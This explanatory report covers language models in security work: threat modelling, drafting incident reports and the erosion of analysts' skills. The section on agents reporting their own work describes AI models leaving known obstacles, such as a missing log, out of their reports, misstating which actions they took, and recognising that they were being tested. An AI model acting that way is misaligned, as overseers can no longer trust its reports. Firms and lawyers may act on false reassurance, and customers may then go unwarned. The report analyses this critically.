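| **Generic** | An attacker guesses an employee's password by trying many | Limit login attempts and require a second factor |
| **Local** | When the bank link fails, a clerk emails the payment list to the bank as a spreadsheet, which a colleague could alter first | Have a second person compare the spreadsheet with the approved claims |

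A model could work out the first threat from the order of the steps in the description. The second applies to almost any system with a login, and the firm's single sign-on already limits attempts and requires a second factor. The third depends on a workaround that nobody wrote down. The engineer may not know about it, but it might well come up in a meeting that included the clerk.

SE Radio's host had seen a case of the second kind, when STRIDE GPT recommended adding a second login factor to a hobby project that already used single sign-on. The host thought this was excessive.

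In the blog post *Threat Modeling with LLMs* (2025), a practitioner gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a deliberately sparse description of a fictional diet-planning service and judged each result. The model described how an attacker could use a stolen access key to pose as a client, and noted which defences existed and which were missing. It also warned twice about SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into an input field. The practitioner accepted that warning because the description mentioned no defence, though some engineers would consider it dated.

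The author called this the most impressive threat model they had seen, but their earlier threat models of the same service were public, so Gemini may have trained on them. They also doubted that a model could do the whole job, because so much of what matters is "unwritten context", such as business priorities and design decisions made in conversation.

### Two tests on 5G networks

In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) tested whether models could sort threats into the STRIDE categories. The models received the names of six known threats to 5G mobile networks and had to list every category that applied to each, which makes 36 yes-or-no judgements. They did not have to find any threats themselves. The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-2 and Perplexity's Sonar.

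The models averaged 63% accuracy when given only the threat's name, and 71% when also given worked examples and internet access. One of the examples closely resembled one of the six threats and had the same labels, which explains part of the gain. The best model averaged 72% across all prompts.

These scores are less impressive than they look because only 14 of the 36 entries in the answer key are "yes". A program that never assigned any category would be 61% accurate. Accuracy has the same problem in triage, where attacks are rare and a program can score well by mostly answering "no".

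The models' typical failure was to miss second-order threats, which arise when one attack makes another possible. In almost every run, they labelled eavesdropping on an internal link as information disclosure only. The answer key also lists spoofing and tampering, because an eavesdropper may be able to replay captured traffic. A team that relied on the models' labels might encrypt the link but not block replayed messages. The models also tended to overlook repudiation when an attacker sits between two parties and alters their messages, even though a sender could then deny having sent the altered version.

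Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong are debatable. All five models labelled the impersonation of a network component as spoofing, which seems reasonable. The answer key marks this as wrong because it is written from the phone user's point of view and records only the disclosure of the user's data. AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy acknowledge that their key may not be the only valid one.

A year later, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026), in *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, used the same six threats to test eight small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the eight had extra training on telecommunications or security texts. The researchers tried 52 combinations of model, prompt and settings, and scored each one by F1, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

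F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

They then reduced the score in proportion to the share of unusable answers. The best result was 68.75%, from Llama 3.1 8B with worked examples. A program that assigned all six categories to every threat would have 100% recall, 39% precision and an F1 of 56%. Only 8 of the 52 combinations scored higher. The extra training did not reliably help, and no model ever reported being unable to decide.

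Neither study gives much idea of how the strongest models of late 2026 would perform. Sorting threats is also a minor part of the work, since a team that puts a real threat in the wrong category has still found it. Missing a second-order threat matters more, because the threat may need its own defence.

### What makes a generated threat useful?

Older tools apply a fixed table of STRIDE categories to each part of a diagram and produce statements such as "User can be spoofed". In *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues contrast this with a language model's output for a face-recognition login. The model described an attacker who fools the camera with a high-quality photograph or video of the real user, which gives an engineer something specific to test.

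Verreydt and colleagues argue that a useful threat description identifies the design flaw and proposes a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the system being modelled. Their examples from ChatGPT and STRIDE GPT meet that standard unevenly. STRIDE GPT's output included a good explanation of why the theft of stored face data matters, since an attacker could use the data to identify people or train a spoofing model. But it also listed logging login attempts as a threat, although logging is a defence. The researchers regard ChatGPT's description of attackers who try many inputs in turn, and its recommendation of lockouts, as mindless repetition of common knowledge.

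Verreydt and colleagues observe that evaluations mostly measure precision and recall, and most do not assess usefulness. *Auspex* (2025), a paper on another threat-modelling tool, notes that none of the earlier work it reviews shows whether threat modellers find such systems valuable.

### People with and without a model

Experiments that compare people with and without a model are rare, and the two below tested students working individually. Mbaka and Tuma (2024), in *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models*, ran a pilot with 41 master's students. Each student read about two common software tasks, then selected the threats they thought were realistic from a list of 20, half real and half bogus. The researchers randomly varied whether students had a data flow diagram, GPT-3.5, both or neither.

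| What students had besides the text | Real threats accepted (of 10) | Bogus threats accepted (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 | 3.1 |
| Diagram | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.4 | 4.7 |
| Diagram and GPT-3.5 | 8.1 | 7.4 |

Students with the model accepted more threats, both real and bogus, and all 21 of them took its first piece of advice. Those with only the model judged an average of 14.7 of the 20 threats correctly, compared with 14.3 for those with no aid, so the model mostly made students more likely to accept a threat. Students with both aids accepted bogus threats almost as often as real ones. Each group had only about ten novices and the model is now very old, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern looks like over-reliance.

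The students also worked from a finished list, so the pilot could not show whether a model makes people overlook threats that nobody has listed.

Fujs, Vavpotič and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Cybersecurity Requirements*, asked 23 postgraduates to propose 15 security requirements for a web application they were building, pick the six most important, and rate those six for risk, cost and other qualities. Twelve could use any language model, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those of the other eleven. This is little evidence of whether using a model helped, because the researchers did not assess the requirements, and a study this small could detect only large differences.

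### A list or an understanding?

People who disagree about using language models for threat modelling often disagree about what it is meant to produce. A model that writes a list of threats as good as the team's can replace the meeting and save time, if the list is the goal. But if the goal is for the team to understand its own design, most of the benefit may come from the meeting.

For example, an engineer who has worked out why approved claims are vulnerable until Friday will probably object when a colleague suggests paying them monthly. An engineer who was given the same threat as item 17 in a list of 44 may not make the connection. Both teams would have the same list, but only the team that worked out the threats could use it to judge a change that the list doesn't mention.

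Adam Shostack, who popularised the four questions, leans towards the second view. He argues in *How could LLMs change threat modeling*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, that much of the work in threat modelling is writing and refining records, but much of the value comes from taking part. Participants notice trust boundaries and find better architectures, but they have little reason to write down a design they considered and dropped.

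Shostack's experience of teaching a course on threat modelling with AI supports this view. According to *Lessons from Threat Modeling Intensive With AI*, on the same blog, one student gave ChatGPT the same prompt three times and got 20 threats in one run and 44 in another. Unless the longer list split the same threats more finely, the shorter one missed at least 24. Some participants got more than 50 pages of output, which nobody wanted to review. When people reviewed the output, one reaction was "Before this course, I would have accepted this as a good threat model!"

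In another post, *LLM Threat Modeling Is Fun*, Shostack adds that no one on the course wanted to stop producing and start evaluating. Chatbots prompt users to keep producing by encouraging them and suggesting next steps. A third post, *Mansplaining your threat model, as a service*, argues that people need some skill in threat modelling to judge the output. It also argues that the output's confident tone persuades people and that reading it is tedious and tiring.

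Newer models have not changed Shostack's mind. In May 2026, *Claude Opus 4.7 and Threat Modeling* called that model's analysis of a short program bad but credible enough to convince a non-expert. The analysis opened with assets and attackers instead of the four questions, and its list of assets mixed things worth protecting with methods of attack. This criticism is partly about method. The analysis also identified hard-coded passwords, SQL injection and other flaws that a developer would want to fix, so it was useful to someone who only wanted a list. Shostack's stronger point is that the muddle makes it hard to know what a better threat model would have found.

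Shostack sells courses in threat modelling, which gives him a reason to stress human skill, but he also advises IriusRisk, a company that sells AI tools for threat modelling. The evidence is mostly classroom anecdotes. Neither Mbaka and Tuma nor Fujs and colleagues tested how well participants understood the system afterwards, so nobody has really measured the loss that Shostack fears.

Doing the work by hand doesn't guarantee understanding either. When Shostack joined Microsoft, its threat modelling process had 17 steps, and the first produced a list of assumptions that nobody used. A fair comparison would compare the model with the meetings teams actually hold, some of which probably teach participants very little.

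### The case for automation

Without a generated threat model, many systems would have none. Adams told SE Radio that most organisations cannot afford the expertise to examine every system. He estimated that a reasonable threat model of a typical business system takes 20–25 hours, and that STRIDE GPT cuts this by at least 75%, even allowing about half a day to check the output. On those figures, a security architect with 200 hours a year could cover 32–40 systems instead of 8–10. The estimate is rough and comes from the tool's creator, but even a much smaller saving would let a team cover systems it now ignores.

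Shostack concedes that a model might improve security if the alternative is no threat modelling, or threat modelling by untrained people. Refusing to use one in those cases would be under-reliance, much like leaving alerts unread when a model could investigate them.

A model can also repeat the work whenever the system changes. Many organisations do threat modelling once, at the start, but Adams would like even small code changes to trigger a new threat model. People miss threats too, and Adams said some teams had found valid new ones with STRIDE GPT after giving it only an ordinary description of the system.

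Newer agents can read the code itself, so they depend less on what someone remembered to describe. *STRIDE GPT*, the project's own page, describes an agent that plans an analysis, explores each part of the code, and then looks for threats that involve more than one part. In version 0.20, software checks every piece of code the agent quotes as evidence against the actual file before recording the threat.

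But threat modelling is most valuable at the design stage, when changes are cheap and there is no code yet for an agent to read. Adams had worked on Britain's smart-meter programme, where correcting a bad design after installing millions of meters would have cost billions of pounds. An agent also wouldn't learn about the clerk's spreadsheet from reading the expenses system's code.

### Why nobody notices a missing threat

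A team can check a model's triage by reopening closed alerts, but it has no similar record of the threats a model left off a threat list. To calculate the list's recall, the team would need to know how many real threats exist, which is what it is trying to find out.

Nothing alerts the team when a language model omits a threat. If an intruder later attacks that way, the investigators may never check whether the old threat model covered it. A list of 44 threats also looks thorough, and its length discourages people from looking for more.

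An error in STRIDE GPT made a partial analysis look complete. The agent planned its work from a sample of file names taken in alphabetical order, so one large folder early in the alphabet could fill the sample. On crAPI, a practice application with six services, the agent left two services out of its plan, but the tool still reported the run as complete. Version 0.20 samples files from every folder and marks any planned part that the agent did not reach. These changes help, as does checking the quoted code, but they cannot reveal a threat that the agent failed to identify.

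Researchers can test a threat-modelling tool on systems whose flaws they already know, checking whether the tool's list of threats covers each flaw. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) compares ThreMoLIA, a tool that uses a language model, with Microsoft's conventional threat-modelling tool on two deliberately vulnerable applications. A team could test its own tool in the same way, but the model may have seen public practice applications in training, and a good score on them would not show that the tool can find threats specific to the firm.

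### Keeping the team thinking

A simple safeguard is for the team to draw the system and list the threats it sees before anyone opens the tool. The team then has to think about the design and has its own view to compare with the model's, as in the experiments where people judged first.

The comparison also gives a rough idea of what both lists missed. If the team finds *a* real threats, the model finds *b*, and *m* appear on both lists, the estimated total is

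*N* ≈ *ab* / *m*.

A formula biologists use to estimate fish populations can also estimate how many threats both the team and the model missed. If the team finds 12 real threats and the model finds 20, with 8 in common, the estimated total is 30 (12 × 20 ÷ 8). The two lists together contain 24, so about six are missing from both. The formula assumes that the lists are independent, but in practice both will tend to include the obvious threats, so the true number missing is probably higher.

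Another approach is to have the model ask the questions. Shostack quotes the security engineer Izar Tarandach, who recommends treating the model as a friend who asks awkward questions and warns against letting it file threats automatically. Pure Storage's *Leveraging LLMs for STRIDE Threat Modeling* describes a chatbot that asked the team about components, outside dependencies and trust boundaries. *Threat Modeling with LLM support*, from the consultancy inovex, describes a chatbot that interviews teams with little security expertise, and reports that this improves their understanding. Both companies are describing their own use of the method, so this is weak evidence that it works.

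In a post also called *Threat Modeling with LLMs*, a developer describes a small test at Carnegie Mellon University. The developer found that models given only a description tend to invent details of the architecture, and so built a system in which one model interviews the engineer, another decides when there is enough detail, and the engineer checks the account of attackers, entry points, assets and assumptions. On one sample application, the system's recall was 0.86 and its precision 0.46, compared with 0.43 and 0.14 for STRIDE GPT. The scores fit a reference list of only seven general threats, of which the interview system found six and STRIDE GPT three. The developer chose not to publish the research formally, partly because the sample was too small.

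The developer also expects the interview to become unnecessary, since an agent that reads the code can answer most of the questions itself. That may well be right if the aim is to produce a list of threats. But without the interview, the engineer would no longer have to explain the system, which is a loss if the aim is understanding.

Teams can also give the model smaller tasks, which Shostack has found it handles more reliably. For example, it can check each feature request as it arrives. Shostack tried this with a request that a user be able to add, view and remove items on a list. The model could not open the security checklist mentioned in the prompt, but rewrote the request anyway so that a "privileged user" could "securely" do the same things. A developer can't tell from "securely" what to build, and "privileged" could shut ordinary users out of the feature. But an answer this short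 is easy to read closely, and someone who knows what the feature is for should spot the change.

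## Can a model write the incident report?

A language model can write a useful first draft of an incident report, but someone who knows the evidence needs to correct it before anyone relies on it. When Google tested this in 2024, analysts pointed out factual errors in the model's unedited summary in 42% of comparisons. Current models write much better, but they can still leave out what they failed to check, and a reader is unlikely to notice.

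### Who reads the report?

Managers, customers, regulators, lawyers and other analysts use the same report for different purposes, so different errors in it harm them. The examples below come from the clerk's case.

| Reader | What they use the report for | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | Deciding what to repair | The report blames a guessed password, so they pay for longer passwords and do nothing about fake login pages |
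| Customers | Deciding how to protect themselves | The report omits the stolen invoices, so a customer pays a forged one |
| Regulators | Judging whether the firm met its duties | The firm has filed a false statement and must correct it, and may face a penalty |
| Lawyers | Deciding whom the firm must notify | The report gives the wrong date of discovery, so the firm misses a deadline |
| Other analysts | Recognising the next similar attack | The report leaves out the forwarding rule, so nobody looks for one next time |

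### Google's test

Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, tested summaries of real incidents with 18 of Google's security analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. The researchers chose 50 closed cases from 2022 and 2023, ten from each of five common kinds. A human analyst had already written a short summary of each case. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the rest of the case file, including the analysts' running comments, and asked it for a summary of two or three sentences.

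Fifteen of the analysts then read case files and compared the two summaries of each case, without being told which was which. They preferred the human summary in 61% of 211 comparisons. The researchers sorted the analysts' reasons into categories, and the error rates below are based on those categories.

| Kind of incident | Preferred the human summary | Model omitted important details | Model made factual errors |
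|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 67% | 23% | 51% |
| Hijacked machines mining cryptocurrency | 49% | 26% | 42% |
| Exposed passwords or keys | 60% | 38% | 43% |
| Malicious software | 79% | 62% | 40% |
| Phishing | 49% | 24% | 34% |
| **All** | **61%** | **35%** | **42%** |

Analysts mentioned factual errors in the human summaries in only 4% of comparisons. Some of the model's errors were subtle, such as a summary which implied that the firm's defences had blocked a malicious program before it ran, when its first stage had run. In others, the model invented details. One summary claimed that the "project owner is working to improve security measures", although nothing in the case file mentioned this. A manager who read that sentence might assume that someone was already fixing the problem.

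The human summaries had gaps too. In 41% of comparisons, analysts credited the model with relevant details, many of them missing from the human version. One human summary left out how the attacker got in and the several accounts they created.

The error rates are approximate because they count only the errors that analysts chose to mention, and nobody checked every statement against the case file. Analysts probably missed some errors. Each summary also appeared in about four comparisons, so one bad summary could count several times. One analyst reported "hallucinations" in a human-written summary, apparently believing that the model had written it.

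The instructions may have caused some of the model's errors. They required two or three sentences without technical words, which makes it hard to include the details of a malicious program. They also required the summary to cover what was being done to resolve the incident and any next steps. If the case file lacked this information, the requirement could have led the model to invent it, despite another instruction to stick to the facts. One of the sample summaries ended by stating that the project held no sensitive data. The paper does not report that Gemini copied this sentence into other cases, but a team writing similar instructions should avoid reassuring conclusions in its examples.

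### Editing the model's draft

In the next part of the study, analysts wrote 142 summaries of cases that were new to them. They started 75 from the model's draft and the rest from a blank page. They corrected at least one factual error in 59% of the drafts and typically changed about a quarter of the text.

Two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier experiments then compared each edited draft with the original human summary. They preferred the edited draft in 77% of 150 comparisons and the original in 11%, and rated the two about equal in the rest.

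This result is good evidence that an analyst working with a model can produce a summary that other analysts like, but weaker evidence that the model improved the summary. The analysts who wrote the original summaries were doing their daily work, possibly under pressure, whereas the editors had a list of what a good summary should contain and knew they were in a study. A fairer comparison would have used the summaries analysts wrote from scratch during the same experiment, but the two judges did not see those. The judges also gave only a preference, so the study does not show how many of the model's errors remained after editing.

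Editing a draft took 250 seconds on average, and writing from scratch took 310. With so few summaries, that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.208). Analysts probably spent much of the time reading an unfamiliar case file, which they would not need to do if they had just investigated the incident. They found editing easier than writing for 48% of the drafts and harder for 17%.

Of the 13 analysts who answered a final survey, seven preferred to start from a draft and five preferred to work alone. The main complaint was the effort of checking facts. One analyst said the draft "works like a charm" when its facts are right but takes longer than writing from scratch when it contains fabrications. Analysts cannot know in advance whether a draft is accurate, so they have to do some checking even when it is.

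### What newer models change

Gemini 1.5 Flash was already an old model when the study appeared in August 2025, so its error rates should not be applied to current models. Kramer and colleagues expected better models and instructions to improve the results.

Newer models are much better at related work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports results on Harvey LAB-AA, which tests whether a model can find the relevant facts across several legal documents and write something accurate that meets every requirement. GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Claude Fable 5.2, a leading model released the same month. Writing an incident report takes similar skills, so a current model would probably invent fewer details than Gemini did.

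Completeness may improve more slowly. Even the best agent in the SecRespond tests left problems out of its reports, and an agent can't report problems it didn't find. In the Google study, human analysts had already investigated the incidents and written down what they found. A SOC that uses an agent for both the investigation and the report loses that separate record.

### When an agent reports on its own work

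An agent that writes up its own investigation may leave out the parts it could not do. In two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller related model, Sol, were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to omit obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI found that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduced these omissions.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's summary, which describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". These are obstacles that the model had met and still left out. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the company's safety tests, has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but whether the model meant to conceal an obstacle makes little difference to someone who relies on the model's report.

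A related problem had already contributed to OpenAI's decision to drop a release. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, that model sometimes failed to disclose accurately which actions it had or had not taken. OpenAI's tests show that an otherwise better model can be worse at describing the limits of its work, but they did not concern incident reports and cannot show how often an agent in a SOC would misreport its actions. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, so its behaviour in tests may not reliably indicate how it behaves elsewhere.

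The clerk's case shows how much harm such an omission could do. One colleague's account also had a login from the foreign address. Suppose this colleague could open a shared folder of customers' bank details, and the firm asks an agent to find out whether the intruder copied anything. The agent searches the email logs and finds nothing unusual. It then tries to open the file download log for that weekend, but the log is missing. It writes in its report that "no evidence of data theft was found."

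The sentence is true, but a manager or lawyer will probably take it to mean that the agent looked in the right place. How reassuring it should be depends on the search. If *p* is the probability of theft before the search, and *s* is the probability that the search would have revealed a theft, then the probability of theft after finding nothing is

*p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

The same sentence could appear in three reports that leave different probabilities of theft. Suppose *p* is 30%. With a complete download log and a 90% chance of spotting a theft, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 4%. If the log covers only half the weekend, so that *s* is 45%, the probability is still about 19%. If the log is missing and no other record would show a download, *s* is zero and the probability stays at 30%.

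That sentence might lead the firm's lawyer to decide not to notify customers, who would then have no reason to watch their accounts. A reviewer who checked the report against its evidence would find no mistake, because the email logs contain nothing unusual. An honest version would read: "We found no sign of theft in the email logs. We could not check file downloads because the log for 7–8 March is missing."

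A team should therefore take the list of completed and failed searches from the software that ran them, as in the AIDA system. If the report template prints that list next to the conclusion, readers can see that the log is missing even if the model omits this. The analyst still has to check whether the agent skipped a search that would have shown a theft.

People editing a report can also remove a warning, as analysts in the university SOC did when they deleted their agent's statements of uncertainty. An analyst can be right to resolve a doubt, but the report should then explain what resolved it.

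### Summaries of threat intelligence

Security teams also read reports written by others, including threat intelligence, which is information about attackers, their methods and the traces they leave, such as the network addresses they use. Far more of it arrives each day than a team can read. The practitioners Thurner and colleagues interviewed liked having models summarise it, and one security chief argued that generating language is what the models were built for.

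In *Large Language Models are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025), Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma tested three models on 350 threat reports. They found that the models did not perform well enough on reports of realistic length, gave inconsistent answers and were overconfident. Worked examples and further training helped only partly. Thurner and colleagues cite the study as evidence that models omit critical details, and warn that a small oversight in a security operations centre can let an attacker go undetected.

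The practitioners and the researchers may both be right, because they had different uses in mind. One manager interviewed valued summaries because it is hard to know where to start with so much material. A summary that leaves out half the details can still be good enough for choosing which reports to read, but it is much less suitable as a replacement for the report.

Suppose a bulletin about the campaign that caught the clerk lists 12 addresses the attackers used, and the model's summary lists only 10. A team that searches its SIEM for those 10 may find nothing and conclude that the attackers never reached it, even though one of the two missing addresses is in its logs. Ordinary software can copy the addresses exactly, so there is little reason to use a model for that. The model can still explain who the attackers are and what they seem to want, since a missing detail there is less likely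 to spoil a search.

### Can another model grade the report?

If checking a report takes too long, a team might ask a second model to do it. Okada, Oba and Yanai (2026), in *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!*, built a system for grading SOC reports at Panasonic. Official guidelines are often too abstract to score against, so they first wrote a checklist of what makes a report good, drawing on 13 guidelines and handbooks and on interviews with 15 practitioners from eight organisations.

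The practitioners cared more about content than about spelling or style. The checklist includes questions such as:

- Does the report open with a clear conclusion that a reader can grasp quickly?
- Are the next steps concrete and in order of priority?
- Does the report explain the effect on the business or its customers?
- Does it suit the reader's role and knowledge?
- Are the facts accurate, with assumptions and limits made explicit?
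- Does it use local knowledge, such as what the affected machine is for?

A model then grades each report against the checklist and suggests improvements. Okada and colleagues found that its ratings matched experienced practitioners' judgements better than existing automatic methods did, and that its comments were more specific and easier to act on. Such feedback could be quite useful to a junior analyst who would otherwise wait days for a senior colleague's comments, or never get any.

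However, the grader receives only the report, so it can detect that the report gives no evidence for its conclusion but can't check whether the evidence exists. Gemini's invented sentence about the project owner might even have raised the grade, because it sounds like a next step. For the missing download log, a good grader might flag that the report doesn't say which logs the agent searched, and that alone would justify using one. But even if a report listed every log the agent claimed to have searched, a high grade wouldn't show that the agent had searched them.

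A team could also give the grader the case file and ask it to trace each statement to a source. Kramer and colleagues similarly suggest having a model check that every finding in its summary matches something an analyst recorded. Such checks should catch many invented statements, but they would not reveal an obstacle that nobody recorded.

### Deadlines

A firm may have to send a first report long before it understands the incident. The table lists the main deadlines in the European Union and the United States, as originally adopted.

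| Rule | Who must report | First deadline | Later duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), EU | Organisations responsible for personal data | 72 hours after becoming aware of a breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high |
| NIS2 Directive, EU | Larger organisations in important sectors, such as energy and health | 24 hours after becoming aware of a significant incident | Fuller notice within 72 hours; final report a month after that notice |
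| Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), EU | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | 4 hours after classifying an incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware of it | Update within 72 hours of the first notice; final report within a month of the latest update |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule of 2023, US | Companies listed on US stock markets | 4 business days after deciding that an incident is material, meaning important to investors | Amend the filing when missing information becomes available |
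| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, US | Operators of critical infrastructure, once the final rule takes effect | 72 hours after reasonably believing that a covered incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | Update when substantial new information emerges |

Legislators continue to revise these rules. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the GDPR reporting deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to report to breaches that carry a high risk. American states also have their own laws on notifying customers. A firm should check the current texts before an incident and keep the deadlines where its analysts can find them at any hour.

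The minute that Google's analysts may have saved per summary hardly matters against a 72-hour deadline. A model could help more when one incident requires several notices in different forms and languages for different readers, though it could also repeat the same mistake in all of them.

The GDPR lets a firm supply information in stages, and the SEC rule lets a company state that something is not yet known and add it later. A firm that doesn't know whether the intruder copied the bank details can therefore say so in its report. The risk is that a model will fill in every part of the form, even where the answer isn't known. The GDPR notice must describe the measures that the firm has taken or proposes to take, and Gemini invented this kind of detail.

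### Who answers for a wrong statement?

The organisation that files an incident report is responsible for it, whether a person or a model wrote it. Under the GDPR, the duty to notify falls on the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. An outside SOC that handles data for that organisation must tell it about a breach without undue delay, but the organisation keeps the duty to notify. Failing to notify properly can lead to a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. NIS2 requires senior managers to approve and oversee security measures and allows countries to hold them liable for the organisation's failures.

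A statement can mislead by leaving something out. In October 2024, the SEC charged the communications company Avaya with misleading investors about an intrusion. Avaya had disclosed that the intruder read a limited number of emails, but according to the SEC, it knew that the intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in the company's cloud storage. Avaya paid $1 million to settle, without admitting or denying the findings.

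No one blamed a model in that case, which centred on what the company knew. If an agent had found the evidence about the files and left it out of its report, the company's managers might not have known about it. That might affect the penalty, but the filing would still have misled investors. The company would also have to explain why it filed the agent's account without checking it. It might recover some money from the model's supplier if the contract allowed it, but it would still have to correct the filing.

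### What an analyst learns by writing

Analysts who have a model write the report would lose a chance to think the case through, even if the model made no mistakes. One of Google's analysts valued writing summaries because "it forces me to zoom out of the details of a case". Writing the summary let the analyst check that the investigation had answered its original questions, followed every lead reasonably far and made sense from end to end. It also helped the analyst remember the case when asked about it weeks or months later.

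Suppose the investigator in the clerk's case writes, "The clerk entered the password on a fake page on Friday, and the intruder first logged in at 3.14 on Sunday." On writing "first", the investigator might realise that nobody has checked Saturday. A search might then show that the intruder had already logged in from a second foreign address and read the mailbox. A model could write the same sentence from the case notes, and an analyst who checked it only against those notes would find that it matched.

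This benefit is plausible and resembles what engineers gain by working out threats to their own design, but nobody has measured it well. The only evidence for it in the Google study is one analyst's comment. The participants summarised incidents they had not been asked to investigate during the experiment, so the study could not test whether writing helps investigators find gaps in their own work.

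Analysts can keep most of the benefit of writing a report without writing every word. The investigator could write the timeline, the conclusion and a list of unanswered questions before opening the model's draft, then have the model turn them into versions for managers, customers and the regulator. This extra work is worth the time for an intrusion into the payment system. For a phishing email that nobody opened, there is little to reconstruct, and a quick check of the model's draft is probably enough.

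## What happens to analysts' skills over the years?

Nobody has shown how years of working with language models affect security analysts' skills, and no published study seems to have tested the same analysts repeatedly as they came to rely on a model. The evidence consists of an old argument about automation, surveys in which analysts judge themselves, and measurements from other fields. This evidence gives more reason to worry about newcomers than about experts, who have already learned the job.

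Three different things can happen, and a single SOC may see all of them:

- **An expert loses a skill.** An analyst who used to reconstruct intrusions from raw logs hasn't done it for two years, and now works slowly or skips steps.
- **A newcomer never acquires it.** A recruit joins after the agent arrives and has only ever read its reconstructions.
- **Someone learns a new skill.** An analyst gets good at spotting which search an agent should have made and didn't.

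*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses "de-skilling" only for the loss of a skill that someone once had. Each decision to delegate may be reasonable, but together they gradually cause the person to lose the skill. The paper describes this as the most visible kind of loss, because people can compare someone's performance with what it used to be, and in principle the easiest to reverse, by having the person practise the skill again. A new analyst has no earlier performance to compare, so a manager may conclude that the analyst is just average.

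### Bainbridge's argument

The classic account of the problem is by Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*. It concerns industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft, and runs roughly as follows:

1. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator.
2. The operator must watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.
3. Taking over requires skill, and skill requires practice. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and they develop it only by acting and seeing what happens.
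4. The automatic system now does the routine work that used to provide the practice.
5. When the operator does take over, something has usually gone wrong, so the job needs more skill than before and the operator has less.

Bainbridge also worried that later generations of plant supervisors would lack the skills that come from running a plant by hand. The people supervising automated plants in 1983 had once done that work and were "riding on their skills".

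Much of this applies to a SOC. If an agent closes the ordinary foreign logins and passes on only the confusing ones, analysts get the hard cases without the easy ones that would have prepared them. One difference from running a plant is that an analyst can search the logs for what happened before an alert, whereas a plant operator may have to act at once on whatever the instruments show. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for its state. A SIEM can replace some of that preparation, though an analyst facing a fast intruder won't have long to read it.

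Language models also fail on some easy cases, and a missed attack triggers no alert. An analyst may therefore need to take over without any sign that they should.

Staff turnover probably makes the problem more urgent in a SOC. In the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues built their agent, student analysts worked 10–20 hours a week and stayed for one to two years. Within two years of introducing an agent, a team like that could have nobody left who learned the job without one.

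The old routine wasn't always good training, however. *Toss If Perishable* (Hahn, Cherry and colleagues, 2026) describes how SOCs rely on playbooks, step-by-step instructions for each type of incident. Playbooks keep the work consistent but leave little room for reasoning, and analysts who never move beyond them tend to stagnate. Bainbridge saw a similar irony in training operators to follow instructions and then relying on their intelligence. A junior analyst who closed thousands of alerts by following a flowchart may have learned less than one would expect from that much practice.

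In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". This position paper reviews research mostly from outside security. It gives good reasons to expect some loss of skill in a SOC but doesn't estimate how much.

### What analysts say about their skills

The most direct evidence is a survey by the vendor Swimlane of 500 security staff at organisations that already used AI. According to TechCentral.ie, 62% said AI was helping them develop their skills and 24% said it was limiting them. Job satisfaction had improved for 92% of the first group and 91% of the second.

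The near-equal satisfaction is perhaps the most useful result. Help Net Security's *Many expect AI in the SOC to make entry jobs harder* points out that a satisfied analyst might be turning into a senior investigator or might just be enjoying a lighter workload. Managers can't tell which is happening by asking only whether staff like the new tools.

The 62% is much weaker evidence that skills are improving. Analysts judged their own progress, and an analyst who solves more cases with a model may reasonably feel more skilled without being able to solve them alone. The sample also mixed managers with analysts. Self-assessment could also make the 24% too low, since people who never learned a skill may not know they lack it.

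Senior analysts may gain more from models than juniors do. *Security for AI is creating an expertise paradox* reports that 72% of respondents thought senior staff benefit most, because they can recognise false output and correct the model. The other 28% thought juniors benefit most, because models let them do work they couldn't otherwise do. These figures come from the Organizational Behavior 2025 survey by the 451 Alliance, a research panel of technology professionals. They are opinions about who benefits most, so they don't show whose skills grow or shrink. But if the majority is right, people still need expertise of their own to use models well.

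The same article cites research by Anthropic in which programmers who relied heavily on AI did significantly worse when later asked to explain the code. This comes closer to measuring skill, although it studied programmers rather than security analysts.

Two forecasts by the research firm Gartner sound more definite than the evidence allows. In one, which appears in The Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?*, Gartner predicts that basic analysis skills will erode in 75% of SOC teams by 2030. Nobody can check that figure yet, so quoting it as a finding would be misleading.

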